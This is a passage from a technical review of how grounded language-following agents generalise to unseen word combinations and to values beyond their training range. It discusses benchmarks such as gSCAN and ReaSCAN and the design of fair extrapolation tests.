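In the easy mode, however, both networks lost about 20 points on the held-out instructions. In the hard mode, gating has a large advantage mostly because the concatenation agent barely learned the task. It reached only 24 per cent on its training instructions, and picking one of the five objects at random would give 20. Only the medium-mode results suggest that gating helped with recombination. The gated agent lost 14 points there and the concatenation agent lost 26, but each score averages just 100 episodes. The list of instructions also contains 16 phrases in both word orders, such as "tall green torch" and "green tall torch". Both versions have to be on the same side of the split, because otherwise only the word order of the held-out instruction is new.

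Yu and colleagues' maze is simpler, a seven-by-seven grid with up to five objects, but its language is much larger. The agent learns 119 object words, eight colours and nine spatial relations, and follows commands to go to an object, to an object of a given colour, to a square beside an object or to the square between two objects. With no combinations held out, it succeeded in 90.5 per cent of navigation episodes. When Yu and colleagues removed half of the word pairs from training, it succeeded in 84.3 per cent of the episodes whose commands contained a removed pair, about six percentage points lower.

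The success rate was similar in the condition with new words. When half of the object words were left out of all training commands and questions, the success rate on commands with those words was 85.2 per cent. It stayed near its ordinary level as more words were left out, then dropped to 60 per cent when 90 per cent of the object words were missing.

This result depends on the design of the network. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, which it compares with the image features at every location to produce a map of matches. It makes the same comparison to answer questions and to follow commands, so once the agent has learned to give "watermelon" as an answer, it can use the same numbers to find a watermelon on command. Only the map reaches the part of the network that plans movement, so two sentences that pick out the same square lead to the same behaviour.

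Two comparison networks without this shared detector handled new pairs much better than new words. With only 12.5 per cent of the object words missing, their navigation success fell by as much as 80 per cent. One of them still seemed to succeed at commands to go between two objects, but Yu and colleagues found that it had learned the shortcut of looking for any two objects with a gap between them, which did not require recognising either one.

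### Lifting and putting

Yu and colleagues designed their network to separate words. Hill and colleagues instead used a generic network that concatenates image and instruction, as the weaker Doom agent does, and varied the agent's training and surroundings.

In their main environment, a simulated 3D room with everyday objects, the agent lifted 12 kinds of object that it had only practised finding, with almost no errors. A lift counted if the object stayed more than half a metre up for two seconds. The putting task was longer. In a room with a bed, a tray and three small objects, the agent had to find the right object and the right piece of furniture, carry the object there without hitting obstacles such as the head of the bed, and let go gently. It had practised lifting every small object used in the task, but putting only about 20 of them. When told to put the other ten on the bed or the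 tray, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

These are real recombinations of a verb and a noun, but the simulation makes objects easy to handle. The agent grips with a single command, a white box marks any object within reach, and a vertical line under a held object shows where it will land. An object's shape hardly affects how the agent lifts it, so the agent only needs to find the named object, as it did in training, and then carry out a familiar routine.

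### The agent's point of view

Hill and colleagues tested whether the 3D room itself helped by building matching tasks in a grid world that the agent sees from above. They trained five agents in each condition. The scores are percentages.

| Task | World | Trained instructions | Held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | grid world | 99 | 91 |
| Colour and shape | 3D room | 98 | 97 |
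| Putting | grid world, fixed view | 99 | 40 |
| Putting | grid world, view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| Putting | 3D room | 99 | 63 |

The colour and shape task used the block design with four held-out cells. The six-point difference between the two worlds was not significant (p = 0.20). In a separate experiment, agents with the same network scored 100 per cent on the 3D version, three points more than in the table, which gives some idea of how much such scores vary.

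The difference in putting was larger and statistically significant. For this comparison, Hill and colleagues cut the number of objects to ten. In training, the agent practised putting three of them on a bed and only lifted or visited the other seven. In the test, it had to put those seven on the bed. In the grid world, it often carried the wrong object or ran out of time.

Hill and colleagues then changed only the agent's view of the grid world, from the whole nine-by-nine board to a five-by-five window centred on the agent. Training became harder, but the test score rose from 40 to 60 per cent, close to the 63 per cent in the 3D room. This is probably because the agent can appear in any of 81 squares in the fixed view, and a carried object covers the agent's square. The network has to learn what carrying looks like in each square, and three practice objects give it few examples. In the centred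 view, the agent and whatever it carries always appear at the same point in the image.

A smaller window also hides part of the room, which might have forced the agent to remember more. Hill and colleagues tested this with a centred window large enough to show everything. The agents scored 64 per cent, so the hidden squares were not the cause. Making the agent visible behind the object it carried did not help either. Yu and colleagues also centre the image on their agent, and say that this makes navigation easier to learn. This may partly explain why their agent did well in a flat world.

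Movement may help too. Hill and colleagues took the network from their 3D colour and shape agent, replaced its output layer and trained it to identify from one still image whether the described object was on the left or the right. This classifier scored 80 per cent on held-out combinations, while the agent that could walk up to the objects scored 100 per cent. The classifier's score is not much higher than the 75 per cent it could get by understanding only one of the two words. The comparison has a weakness, however, because the still images show the objects from further away and the classifier also made more mistakes on its training instructions (95 per cent correct, against 100).

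### Negation and the number of words

The agent had the most trouble with negation. In the 3D room with two objects, "find a box" rewards the agent for going to the box, and "find a not box" rewards it for going to the other object. The agent was trained on the plain instruction for every object but on the negated instruction for only some, and it was then tested on the negated instruction with eight others.

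| Objects with a negated instruction in training | Trained negations, per cent | Held-out negations, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 | 97 | 60 |
| 100 | 91 | 78 |

An agent that picks one of two objects at random scores 50 per cent. A score of 40 per cent therefore means that, when told to "find a not racket", the agent was more likely to go to the racket than to the other object.

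Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned each negated phrase as the name of a fixed group. With six training objects, including a book, "not book" would mean "any of the other five", and the agent could learn six such groups separately without working out what "not" does to a noun. Those groups would not help it interpret "not racket". This alone would lead to guessing and a score near 50 per cent. The additional errors probably come from the plain instructions, in which "racket" always meant that the agent should go to the racket. However, the agent did not simply ignore "not", because it would then have scored zero.

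The test score may have risen because adding objects makes the groups longer and gives the agent more of them to learn, while the general rule (go to the object that the noun does not describe) stays the same. But only part of the rise clearly comes from the number of words. The list of 40 objects includes all six from the shortest list, while the list of 100 is largely a different collection, with many pieces of furniture and household appliances. The step from 40 to 60 per cent is therefore better evidence for an effect of vocabulary size than the step from 60 to 78. Hill and colleagues also give only one figure for each vocabulary and do not report how much it varied between agents.

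The mixture of words in training can matter as much as their number. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught an agent to follow one-word instructions in a room with two objects. A made-up word such as "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent saw no black things or pencils in other episodes. They then showed it a blue pencil and a black fork and told it to find the "dax". An agent that knew eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the fork, so it had taken "dax" to mean a colour. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose the pencil.

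Neither choice is a mistake, because the training was consistent with both meanings. The same problem can arise in a recombination test when a word has appeared with only one other word in training. The agent may then fail because it learned the other meaning, even if it is good at combining words.

### Does a rich environment produce systematicity?

Hill and colleagues conclude that systematic generalisation may emerge when an agent learns in a rich environment, and that experiments with simplified stimuli can hide it. They suggest this is why their agents did well when other researchers had found that neural networks are poor at recombining what they have learned. The putting scores and the comparison with still images give some support to this explanation.

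Their control experiments support a narrower claim. A centred view recovered 20 of the 23 points that separated the grid world from the 3D room, even though a grid world with a moving window is not a rich environment. The number of practice objects had at least as large an effect. In the 3D room, the agent scored 63 per cent after practising putting with three objects and more than 90 per cent after about 20, although the two versions of the task also differed in other ways. The failure on negation with six words occurred in the 3D room, where the agent had both a first-person view and moving images.

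The samples are also small, with five agents per condition, and the improvement from the centred view only just passed the usual threshold for significance (t = 2.35, where 2.31 is needed). Hill and colleagues note that their most realistic environment is far simpler than the real world, that the agent is easy to control, and that they cannot explain why generalisation appears when it does.

Hill and colleagues also tested whether the regular language of the instructions explains the generalisation by teaching the agent to break the world into parts. They used a grid world with four objects of one kind and four of another. One group of agents received the name of the kind to collect, such as "red square". A second group received no words and had to work out the kind from the reward for their first pick. Counting only episodes in which the first pick was right, both groups did far better than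 chance on colour and shape pairs they had never seen. The agents without language were somewhat worse, but the difference almost disappeared with more training. Hill and colleagues do not treat this as conclusive, but infer that language is not the only cause of the generalisation and may not matter much.

Whether any of this counts as systematicity depends on how strict the standard is. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) take the original argument to be about abilities that depend on each other in both directions. By that standard, an agent that handles 91 per cent of its trained negations and 78 per cent of the new ones falls short, even if it is well above chance. Hill and colleagues, who trained the agent, also say that it is not completely systematic.

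### Practice, determiners and prepositions

Later experiments measured how much training agents need to handle unseen combinations. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained three agents in a 3D room to walk to one of four objects. The objects came in five colours and five shapes. The agents trained on 20 of the colour-shape pairs, and the five on the diagonal of the colour-shape grid were held out. The agents reached an average reward of 9 out of 10 after about 67,000 episodes on the training pairs and about 95,000 on the held-out pairs. A test at 67,000 episodes would therefore have shown a generalisation gap, which closed with more training on the same 20 pairs.

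In another condition, the agents first learned single words, such as "blue" or "cube". They then needed 600 episodes of two-word instructions to reach the same level on the training pairs and 5,500 on the held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues describe these as speed-ups of 100 and 20 times, respectively, but they don't count the 168,000 episodes of single-word training. With those included, the held-out pairs took almost twice as long as they did without single-word training.

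The benefit was clearer on longer instructions. For "red sphere cylinder", the agent had to find a pair made up of a red sphere and a red cylinder. Agents with both stages of training earned an average reward of about 5.5 on three-word instructions without practising them. Agents that had spent the same total number of episodes on two-word instructions had negative average rewards, and on the least familiar combinations they did much worse than agents that had stopped training at 67,000 episodes. The extra practice on two-word instructions had closed the gap on new two-word combinations but seems to have made the agents worse at three-word instructions.

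These agents also received the colour and the shape in separate slots, so they did not have to work out which word named which. When Lin and colleagues replaced the slots with a text encoder trained from scratch, the agents needed about 186,000 episodes to master the held-out pairs. Lin and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger number of weights to train. Agents with an encoder from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, needed only about 73,000 episodes, while those with an encoder from BERT, which was pretrained on text alone, had not mastered the pairs after 200,000.

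In *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, three of the same researchers (Lin, Kumar and Tan, 2025) later extended the method to words for quantity and position. They taught agents eight determiners, including "few" (two or three objects), "many" (seven to nine) and "those". Separately, they taught eight prepositions, such as "above" and "between". Each word again had its own slot. They trained each agent until it succeeded in 80 per cent of episodes, then tested it on held-out instructions in a room with four possible targets.

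| Order of training | Determiners, held-out success in per cent | Prepositions, held-out success in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | 77.5 | 24.8 |
| Four, then eight | 79.0 | 76.1 |
| Two, then four, then eight | 76.0 | 76.4 |

Every agent that reached the 80 per cent mark scored at least 76 per cent on the held-out instructions. The agent that faced all eight prepositions at once had not learned its training instructions after 3.5 million episodes. It scored 24.8 per cent, about what guessing among four targets would give, so its score does not show how well it handles unseen combinations. Agents that started with fewer prepositions did learn the task, in 2.2 to 2.9 million episodes.

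The small gap of one to four points is weaker evidence than it looks, because of the choice of distractors. If the target is "many red cylinders", one distractor has the same colour and shape but another determiner, one has the same determiner but a random colour and shape, and one is random in every respect. An agent that ignores shape and looks for "many red" things would still be right about nine times in ten if the colours are equally common, which is above the 80 per cent at which training stopped. In the table describing the split, each held-out combination pairs a determiner with a shape, while "many" and "red" occur together in training. An agent could therefore pass this test without combining the determiner and shape that it had never seen together.

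## What did the gSCAN grid-world benchmark reveal?

Most of the experiments on agents trained from scratch tested one or two kinds of unseen combination. gSCAN, the benchmark by Ruis and colleagues that includes the "yellow square" test, evaluates a single trained model on seven kinds of novelty. It can therefore show whether a model that recombines colours and shapes can also recombine directions, verbs and adverbs. The name is short for "grounded SCAN", because gSCAN pairs SCAN-style commands with a scene.

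### The grid, the commands and the score

The world is a six-by-six grid containing circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. Objects of sizes 1 and 2 are light. Those of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy, so the agent has to push or pull them twice to move them one cell.

A command has a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of one object and sometimes an adverb. "While spinning" means turning left four times before each step, and "cautiously" means looking both ways first (left, right, right, left). "Hesitantly" means pausing after each step, and "while zigzagging" means alternating between horizontal and vertical steps. The agent outputs a sequence of symbols drawn from a set of six: walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right.

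*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) gives the example "walk to the red small circle while spinning". The agent first has to find the right circle, and "small" means smaller than another red circle in the same grid. The circle is three squares straight ahead. Without "while spinning", the answer would be walk, walk, walk. With it, the agent has to turn left four times before each step, which makes the answer 15 symbols long.

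The agent sees a table of object properties instead of a picture, and it writes its whole action sequence from the starting position. It cannot look again after a wrong turn, so the task is more like translation than the 3D-room tasks of Hill and colleagues are. The agent learns from about 368,000 demonstrations. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. If each symbol had a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the agent would get 86 per cent of 15-symbol answers right but only 65 per cent of 43-symbol answers.

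### Seven kinds of novelty

The baseline of Ruis and colleagues uses recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to read the command and write the actions. It uses an image network to read the grid. The table gives its average exact match over three training runs.

| Test | What training leaves out | Baseline, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 97.7 |
| Yellow square | the words "yellow" and "square" together | 55.0 |
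| Red square | red squares as targets | 23.5 |
| South-west | targets south-west of the agent | 0.0 |
| Small circle | "small" for circles of size 2 | 35.0 |
| Heavy square | pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5 |
| Cautiously | all but one example of the adverb | 0.0 |
| Pull while spinning | this verb with this adverb | 22.7 |

Yellow squares were the target in 16,725 training examples, so only the phrase "yellow square" was new in testing. Red squares had appeared in training only as background objects. When the command referred to "the red square", the baseline succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, less than the 16.7 per cent expected from picking an object at random. It may therefore have learned to avoid red squares.

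Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, a data augmentation method that makes new training examples by swapping fragments that appear in similar contexts. It raised the red-square score to 78.8 per cent, but it did so by creating 83,887 training examples with a red square as the target, so only the phrase "red square" was still new. The swaps also removed every mention of "red circle" from the training commands, and the score on the random split fell to 87.6 per cent.

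The small-circle test checks whether the agent judges size relative to the other objects. In training, commands can call a circle of size 2 "the green circle" or "the big circle", but never "the small circle". An agent that has learned "small" as a fixed size will fail when the other circle is larger. When the command also named a colour, the baseline scored 53 per cent. Such scenes contain exactly two circles of that colour, so the baseline was probably guessing between them.

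In the heavy-square test, the agent must infer from the square's size how many pushes it needs. In training, it pulls squares of size 3 in 7,656 examples, always with two pulls per grid cell. It also pushes circles and cylinders of size 3 in 32,738 examples, so the baseline could have scored well by ignoring shape and treating the square like those objects. That would be easier than what Ruis and colleagues infer from the high score, which is that the baseline can sort objects by weight and apply this to a new verb.

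The south-west test combines two familiar directions. The baseline usually walked all the way west or all the way south and then stopped. The "cautiously" test, unlike the others, is a few-shot test of how quickly the agent learns a new adverb. With 50 examples in training, the score rose only to 4.6 per cent. For the last test, the training data included 66,229 examples with "while spinning" and 68,700 with "pull", but none with both.

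### Finding the target and producing the actions

The baseline did badly on six tests, but *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) showed that three of these failures disappeared with a different network. Together, the six had looked like a general inability to recombine. The new model was a Transformer, a network whose parts exchange information through a mechanism called attention. It had one stream for the words and another for the grid. Cross-modal attention let each stream draw on the other, whereas earlier gSCAN models passed information in only one direction. The right-hand column shows the results without cross-modal attention on the tests where the full model did well.

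| Test | Transformer, per cent | Without cross-modal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.95 | 96.7 |
| Yellow square | 99.9 | 31.4 |
| Red square | 99.3 | 32.4 |
| Small circle | 99.0 | 43.2 |
| Heavy square | 99.98 | 96.5 |
| South-west | 0.0 | |
| Cautiously | 0.0 | |
| Pull while spinning | 22.2 | |

Cross-modal attention made a difference of three points on the random test but 56 to 68 points on the two colour tests and the small-circle test. Two designs that score almost equally well under training conditions can therefore differ greatly on unseen combinations.

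The model still needed a lot of data for the tests it passed. On most of them, accuracy fell sharply when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40 per cent of the demonstrations, or roughly 144,000. When they removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the language, about 110,000 demonstrations remained. The model needed more than 80 per cent of those, or around 90,000, fewer than it needed for the full language.

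Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to how the model combines actions, since it could usually find the target. The agent finished on the right square in 97.9 per cent of episodes in the "cautiously" test and 88.2 per cent in the pulling test, but it did not move in the required manner. They compare these failures to those of models on SCAN, which has no visual scene to interpret. In the south-west test, the agent often reached the right row or the right column, but never both.

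The final square is imperfect evidence, because an agent that pushes or pulls something may correctly finish away from where the target started. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) tested directly whether the difficulty lay in finding the target. They trained a similar Transformer, called GroCoT, with the number of the target's grid square added to each command. It still scored 0 per cent on the south-west and "cautiously" tests and 23.4 per cent on pulling while spinning, so difficulty finding the target does not explain these low scores.

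A new direction is so hard because it can require an unfamiliar sequence of turns. An agent that starts facing east reaches a target in the north-west by turning left twice, walking west, turning right and walking north. To reach the south-west, it must turn left after walking west. The demonstrations always cover the horizontal distance first, so in the plain walking commands a walk to the west either ends at the target or continues with a right turn. The agent has seen targets to the south, but turning left after walking west is new. A red square requires no new movement, since the route to it is the same as the route to a red circle in the same place.

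Sequence length may also contribute to the pulling failure. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, count an average of 43 actions per answer in this test, compared with 14 in training. They also list a maximum of 104 actions in the test and 74 in training, although Ruis and colleagues state that no answer in their test is longer than those in training. If the test does include longer answers, it requires some extrapolation to unseen lengths as well as recombination. Longer answers also give a model more chances to fail exact-match scoring, but this alone cannot explain a score of 22 per cent. A model that gets 99.95 per cent of ordinary answers right would still get more than 99 per cent of these right if it made errors at the same rate per action.

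### Attempts to fix the action tests

Of the general-purpose methods, the one by Spilsbury and colleagues made the most progress on pulling while spinning. For each test command, one network generates related commands for the same grid, such as "push" with the same adverb and "pull" with another. A second network, trained only on the ordinary training data, generates an action sequence for each related command. A third takes up to 16 of these command-action pairs as demonstrations and produces the actions for the original command. While training the third network, the experimenters kept changing which symbol stood for which action, so it had to use patterns in the demonstrations instead of memorising symbols.

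This raised the score on pulling while spinning from 22 to 80 per cent, but the south-west score reached only 3 per cent and the "cautiously" score stayed at 0. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network could practise. Four turns followed by a pull has the same structure as four turns followed by a push, which is common in training. Under any exchange of symbols, the south-west pattern appears in only 6 per cent of the training data and the "cautiously" pattern in 0.0001 per cent. Even when they chose demonstrations with a hand-written rule that could include test answers, the south-west score was only 50 per cent.

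More specialised methods have done better on some of these tests, but often worse on others. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) describes a network whose parts are connected using knowledge of grammar. It scored 11.5 per cent on the south-west test. In the comparison by Spilsbury and colleagues, a 2022 method called recursive decoding scored 43.6 per cent on that test, but only 62 per cent on yellow squares and 57 per cent on red ones. A modular network from the same year, with separately trained parts for perception, navigation and interaction, did well on both adverb tests but scored 0 on the south-west test and 32 per cent on red squares.

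### Objects described by their position

Finding the target had become easy, so Qiu and colleagues made it harder with new commands that describe the target by its relation to a second object, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". The grid also contains another blue square that isn't north of a red circle, so the agent has to use the whole description. They generated about 260,000 examples and held out several combinations, shown here with scores in per cent.

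| What training leaves out | Transformer | Without cross-modal attention | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random test) | 94.7 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as either object | 64.4 | 46.7 | 98.6 |
| Green squares with blue circles | 94.9 | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| Yellow squares as the target | 49.6 | 10.8 | 99.7 |
| Target directly north of the second object | 59.3 | 86.3 | 99.5 |
| Target south-west of the second object | 49.5 | 87.1 | 96.5 |

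Cross-modal attention again helped with unseen colours and shapes, but it lowered scores on unseen positions by 27 to 38 points. Qiu and colleagues suspect the model fitted the training relations too closely. On those relations, it scored slightly higher than the version without cross-modal attention, so a designer relying on the random test would have chosen the model that was worse at new positions.

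A year later, Sikarwar and colleagues nearly solved all six tests with GroCoT, a model that explicitly encodes each grid square's row and column. It builds separate representations of the words and the grid before exchanging information between them. But the researchers chose their best model using a validation set that included examples from the held-out conditions, which makes these scores weaker evidence. Spilsbury and colleagues, who chose their ordinary Transformer by its score on the random gSCAN test, report 99 or 100 per cent on the first four tests but 82 and 81 per cent on the last two. The networks also differ, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from model selection.

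GroCoT handles "south-west of the circle" correctly 96.5 per cent of the time when the phrase describes a target, but it never walks to the south-west correctly in the original benchmark. A compass direction is therefore much easier to recombine when it identifies a target than when it determines a route.

### Commands that depend on word order

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu and colleagues criticised both gSCAN's commands and its distractors. Every gSCAN command has a verb, one object and perhaps an adverb, so a model could follow "walk to the red square cautiously" even if the words were shuffled. SCAN does not have this flaw, because shuffling "walk twice and jump thrice" makes it ambiguous. Most distractors in a gSCAN grid could also change colour, shape or place without changing the right answer.

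ReaSCAN adds relative clauses, as in "push the red circle that is in the same row as the blue square". Word order determines which object is the target and which only helps to locate it. Some distractors become the target if a model swaps the descriptions of the two objects. Others satisfy only one of two clauses, so a model that ignores part of the command is likely to choose the wrong object.

These distractors had a large effect even with nothing held out. On commands with two relative clauses, the gSCAN baseline scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent when Wu and colleagues placed the distractors at random. The network from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, which represents the objects as a graph, was barely affected, scoring 96.9 per cent with these distractors and 98.0 per cent with random ones. It did worse on unseen combinations, scoring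 80.3 per cent on the red-square test in gSCAN and 42.1 per cent in ReaSCAN. ReaSCAN changed both the commands and the scenes, so this drop cannot be attributed to the distractors alone.

GroCoT later scored 93.1 per cent on red squares and 99.6 per cent on the phrase "yellow square". It scored 93.9 per cent on commands that mention two familiar objects never mentioned together in training, and 76.3 per cent on commands with three relative clauses instead of two.

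Its worst result was 27.3 per cent on nested clauses, such as "the circle that is in the same row as the square that is in the same column as the cylinder". Here the second clause uses the cylinder to locate the square. In training, the second clause always began with "and", and both clauses described the first object.

Sikarwar and colleagues argue that this test is unfair because nothing in the training data shows that "and" and "that is" attach the second clause to different objects. When they replaced the second "that is" with "and", GroCoT gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned a meaning that fitted all its training data, much like the agents of Hill, Clark and colleagues that took "dax" to mean a colour. GroCoT scored 85.6 per cent on a fairer version, in which the training data included nested clauses and the test nested them one level deeper.

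Another apparent failure to generalise came partly from the data format. ReaSCAN includes boxes that can contain other objects. If an object sat in the top left corner of a box, the format added the two descriptions together, so the input didn't show which colour belonged to the object and which to the box. When Sikarwar and colleagues separated the descriptions, the score on an unseen pairing of "same size as" and "inside of" rose from 72.7 to 86.0 per cent.

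### Language models and the position in 2026

Early tests of prompted language models used a much simpler task. Sikarwar and colleagues showed the model 30 solved examples, then described a three-by-three grid in words and asked where an object was. With ordinary words, GPT-3 answered 65 per cent of 20 questions correctly and Codex, a related model for writing code, answered 95 per cent. When nonsense words replaced the colours and shapes in the grid, and the models had to work out the mapping from the examples, GPT-3 scored 30 per cent and Codex 25 per cent. Spelling out the mapping in the examples raised Codex to 70 per cent but did not help GPT-3. With only 20 questions, each answer changed the score by five percentage points, and none of the questions required the model to choose actions.

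A hybrid system did much better on the benchmark itself. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used GPT-3 only to translate commands into logical facts, and a program with hand-written rules then worked out the answer. They report the best results on gSCAN at that time. This shows that a language model can parse the commands from a few examples, but because people wrote the rules, it does not show that a network can learn to combine a verb with an adverb.

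Spilsbury and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3.5, to rephrase the gSCAN commands, which increased the vocabulary from 18 words to 859. With these commands, their method scored 59 per cent on pulling while spinning, compared with 19 per cent for an ordinary Transformer. The more varied language made the pulling test harder, while the south-west and "cautiously" scores stayed at 1 and 0 per cent.

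GPT-3 and Codex are now several generations old, and the leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on the full set of gSCAN tests. Some recent research on recombination uses only text. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tests language models on SCAN and three datasets of sentences or questions to translate into formal expressions. Explaining "cautiously" in a prompt would also change the gSCAN test, because the model would apply a stated rule instead of inferring one from a demonstration.

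The tests on finding a target are close to solved among networks trained on gSCAN itself. None of the methods that Spilsbury and colleagues compare does well on all three tests that require new action patterns. Ruis and colleagues also included a test on longer action sequences, which these results don't cover.

### One average, different failures

Sikarwar and colleagues report that GroCoT averaged 60.4 per cent over the seven gSCAN tests with held-out conditions, compared with 32.7 per cent for the baseline. GroCoT scored almost 100 per cent on four tests, 22.9 per cent on pulling while spinning and 0 on the other two. The only gain on the three action tests was 0.2 points, on pulling while spinning (22.7 to 22.9).

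The average also depends on how the researcher weights the tests. Spilsbury and colleagues count 112,880 examples in the "cautiously" test and 11,460 in the heavy-square test. If every example counted equally, GroCoT's average would be about 29 per cent instead of 60.

Two models can also have similar averages but opposite weaknesses. On ReaSCAN, Spilsbury and colleagues' ordinary Transformer scored 67 per cent on commands with three relative clauses, which list several conditions, and 19 per cent on commands with nested clauses, which put one description inside another. Their model that used generated demonstrations scored 28 and 66 per cent on the same two types. Averaged over both types, the models scored 43 and 47 per cent.

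## What happens when an agent is tested beyond the range it was trained on?

A designer can create an extrapolation test by setting any ordered dimension of the context beyond its training range. For example, a designer could ask a robot that has never carried a cup further than 3 metres to carry one 5 metres. The table lists common choices, with invented numbers for a robot arm on a wheeled base. The last column gives a reason the test might be impossible for any agent, which the designer has to rule out first.

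| Dimension | Training | Extrapolation test | What could make it impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction length | up to 12 words | 25 words | the network cuts off long inputs |
| Number of steps | 1 to 3 | 6 | the episode ends too early |
| Number of objects | stacks of 2 to 4 blocks | 7 blocks | the arm cannot reach the top |
| Distance | 1 to 3 m | 5 m | the time limit is too short |
| Object size | cups 6 to 8 cm wide | 10 cm | the gripper opens only 9 cm |
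| Mass | 0.1 to 0.5 kg | 1 kg | the arm is too weak |
| Friction coefficient | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 | the cup slips even at full grip |
| Controller gain | 50 to 100% of the standard setting | 150% | the arm starts to shake |

A controller gain sets how strongly a robot arm's motors correct the difference between the commanded and actual positions. A high gain makes the arm stiff, while a low gain lets it give way when it touches something.

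### Building the test

Suppose the training distances run from 1 to 3 metres, but the designer leaves out everything between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. A test at 2 metres is then an interpolation control. If the agent fails there, it has trouble with distances it has not practised even within the range, so a failure at 5 metres is only weak evidence that going beyond the range caused the problem. The designer then tests the agent at several increasing distances beyond 3 metres and plots success against distance.

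The robot in this example drives at 0.25 metres per second and needs 6 seconds to grasp the cup and set it down, so a trip of d metres takes at least 4d + 6 seconds. Training episodes end after 24 seconds, which is long enough for a 3-metre trip (18 seconds) but not a 5-metre trip (26 seconds). The designer therefore runs the test twice, once with the 24-second limit and once with a limit of 1.5 times the trip's minimum time. The success rates in this example are invented.

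| Distance | Distance beyond the range ÷ width of the range | Minimum time | Success with 24-second limit, per cent | Success with longer limit, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | inside | 16 s | 94 | 94 |
| 2 m | in the gap | 14 s | 92 | 91 |
| 3.5 m | 0.25 | 20 s | 84 | 87 |
| 4 m | 0.5 | 22 s | 49 | 78 |
| 5 m | 1 | 26 s | 0 | 55 |
| 6 m | 1.5 | 30 s | 0 | 20 |

With the old time limit, the agent's ability seems to collapse at 5 metres. With the adjusted limit, it still succeeds more than half the time at that distance, so the old limit caused much of the apparent failure. The average success rate over the four distances beyond 3 metres is 33 per cent with the old limit and 60 per cent with the adjusted one. The agent is nearly as good at 3.5 metres as it is inside the training range, which neither average shows.

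Besides time, the designer can check for other obstacles by having a person steer the robot by remote control at each test distance or, as in a recombination test, by training a second agent with nothing held out. If that person or agent also fails at 6 metres, perhaps because the tray is too small to make out in the camera image, the result at that distance does not measure extrapolation.

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) tested a real robot arm on goals outside its training region and gave it up to 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration to reach them. Because all the demonstrations had goals inside the region, this limit is fair only if the new goals do not take much longer to reach.

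Ndir and colleagues used CARL, a library by Benjamins and colleagues that lets researchers change the physics of standard control tasks. In one task, agents learned to swing up pendulums of five lengths from 0.07 to 1.58, then were tested on ten other lengths from 0.01 to 10. The test set mixes two kinds of unseen value, as four lengths fall between training lengths and six lie outside the range. How extreme the outside values appear also depends on the scale. The longest pendulum exceeds the training maximum by 8.42, while the shortest is only 0.06 below the minimum. As ratios, they are about equally extreme, at 6.3 times the maximum and a seventh of the minimum. For lengths and masses, a plot on a ratio scale is probably the better guide to how unfamiliar a value is.

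In another of these tasks, a car has to climb out of a valley. The training values for engine power run from −5 to 5, where negative values reverse the controls. The test values include 0, which counts as interpolation, but a car without power presumably cannot reach the top under any policy.

### Higher counts and longer instructions

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh et al., 2017) tested counting in a 3D world based on the game Minecraft. The agent had to visit, pick up or transform a given kind of object a given number of times. It trained on the numbers 1, 3 and 5 and was tested on 2, 4, 6 and 7. An episode counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and judged correctly at every step whether the task was finished. The agent succeeded in 97.5 per cent of episodes with the training numbers and 24.9 per cent with the new ones.

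The second score combines interpolation (2 and 4) with extrapolation (6 and 7). If the four numbers were equally common, the agent failed in at least half of the episodes with 2 or 4, even if all its successes came from those episodes, so it also had trouble inside the training range.

A likely reason is that the agent had a separate on/off input for each number, and the one for 6 had never been on during training. This encoding doesn't show that 6 comes after 5 or that 4 falls between 3 and 5, so the agent received each new number as an unseen category.

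Oh and colleagues then added the order of the numbers through a second training objective. The network turns each task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the new objective rewards embeddings that fit analogies based on arithmetic. For example, the step from "pick up 2" to "pick up 5" should equal the step from "transform 3" to "transform 6". The agent needs no practice with six objects for this, because the objective acts only on the embeddings. Success on the new numbers rose to 94.5 per cent. The agent used arithmetic that its designers supplied rather than discovering it from its experience with 1, 3 and 5.

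In the counting test, the agent received codes for the action, object and number instead of a sentence. In a second set of experiments, Oh and colleagues gave it lists of simple English instructions, such as "Pick up 3 pig". It trained on short lists and then had to carry out longer ones in the right order. One network executes the current subtask, while another reads the list and controls when to move on. The agent receives the success reward only after finishing the whole list, so it has to keep track of its own progress. Oh and colleagues report that this design handles longer lists better than several alternatives, and that learning when to switch subtasks is crucial. Longer lists are a favourable case for extrapolation because they mainly require the agent to repeat the same cycle of reading, acting and moving on.

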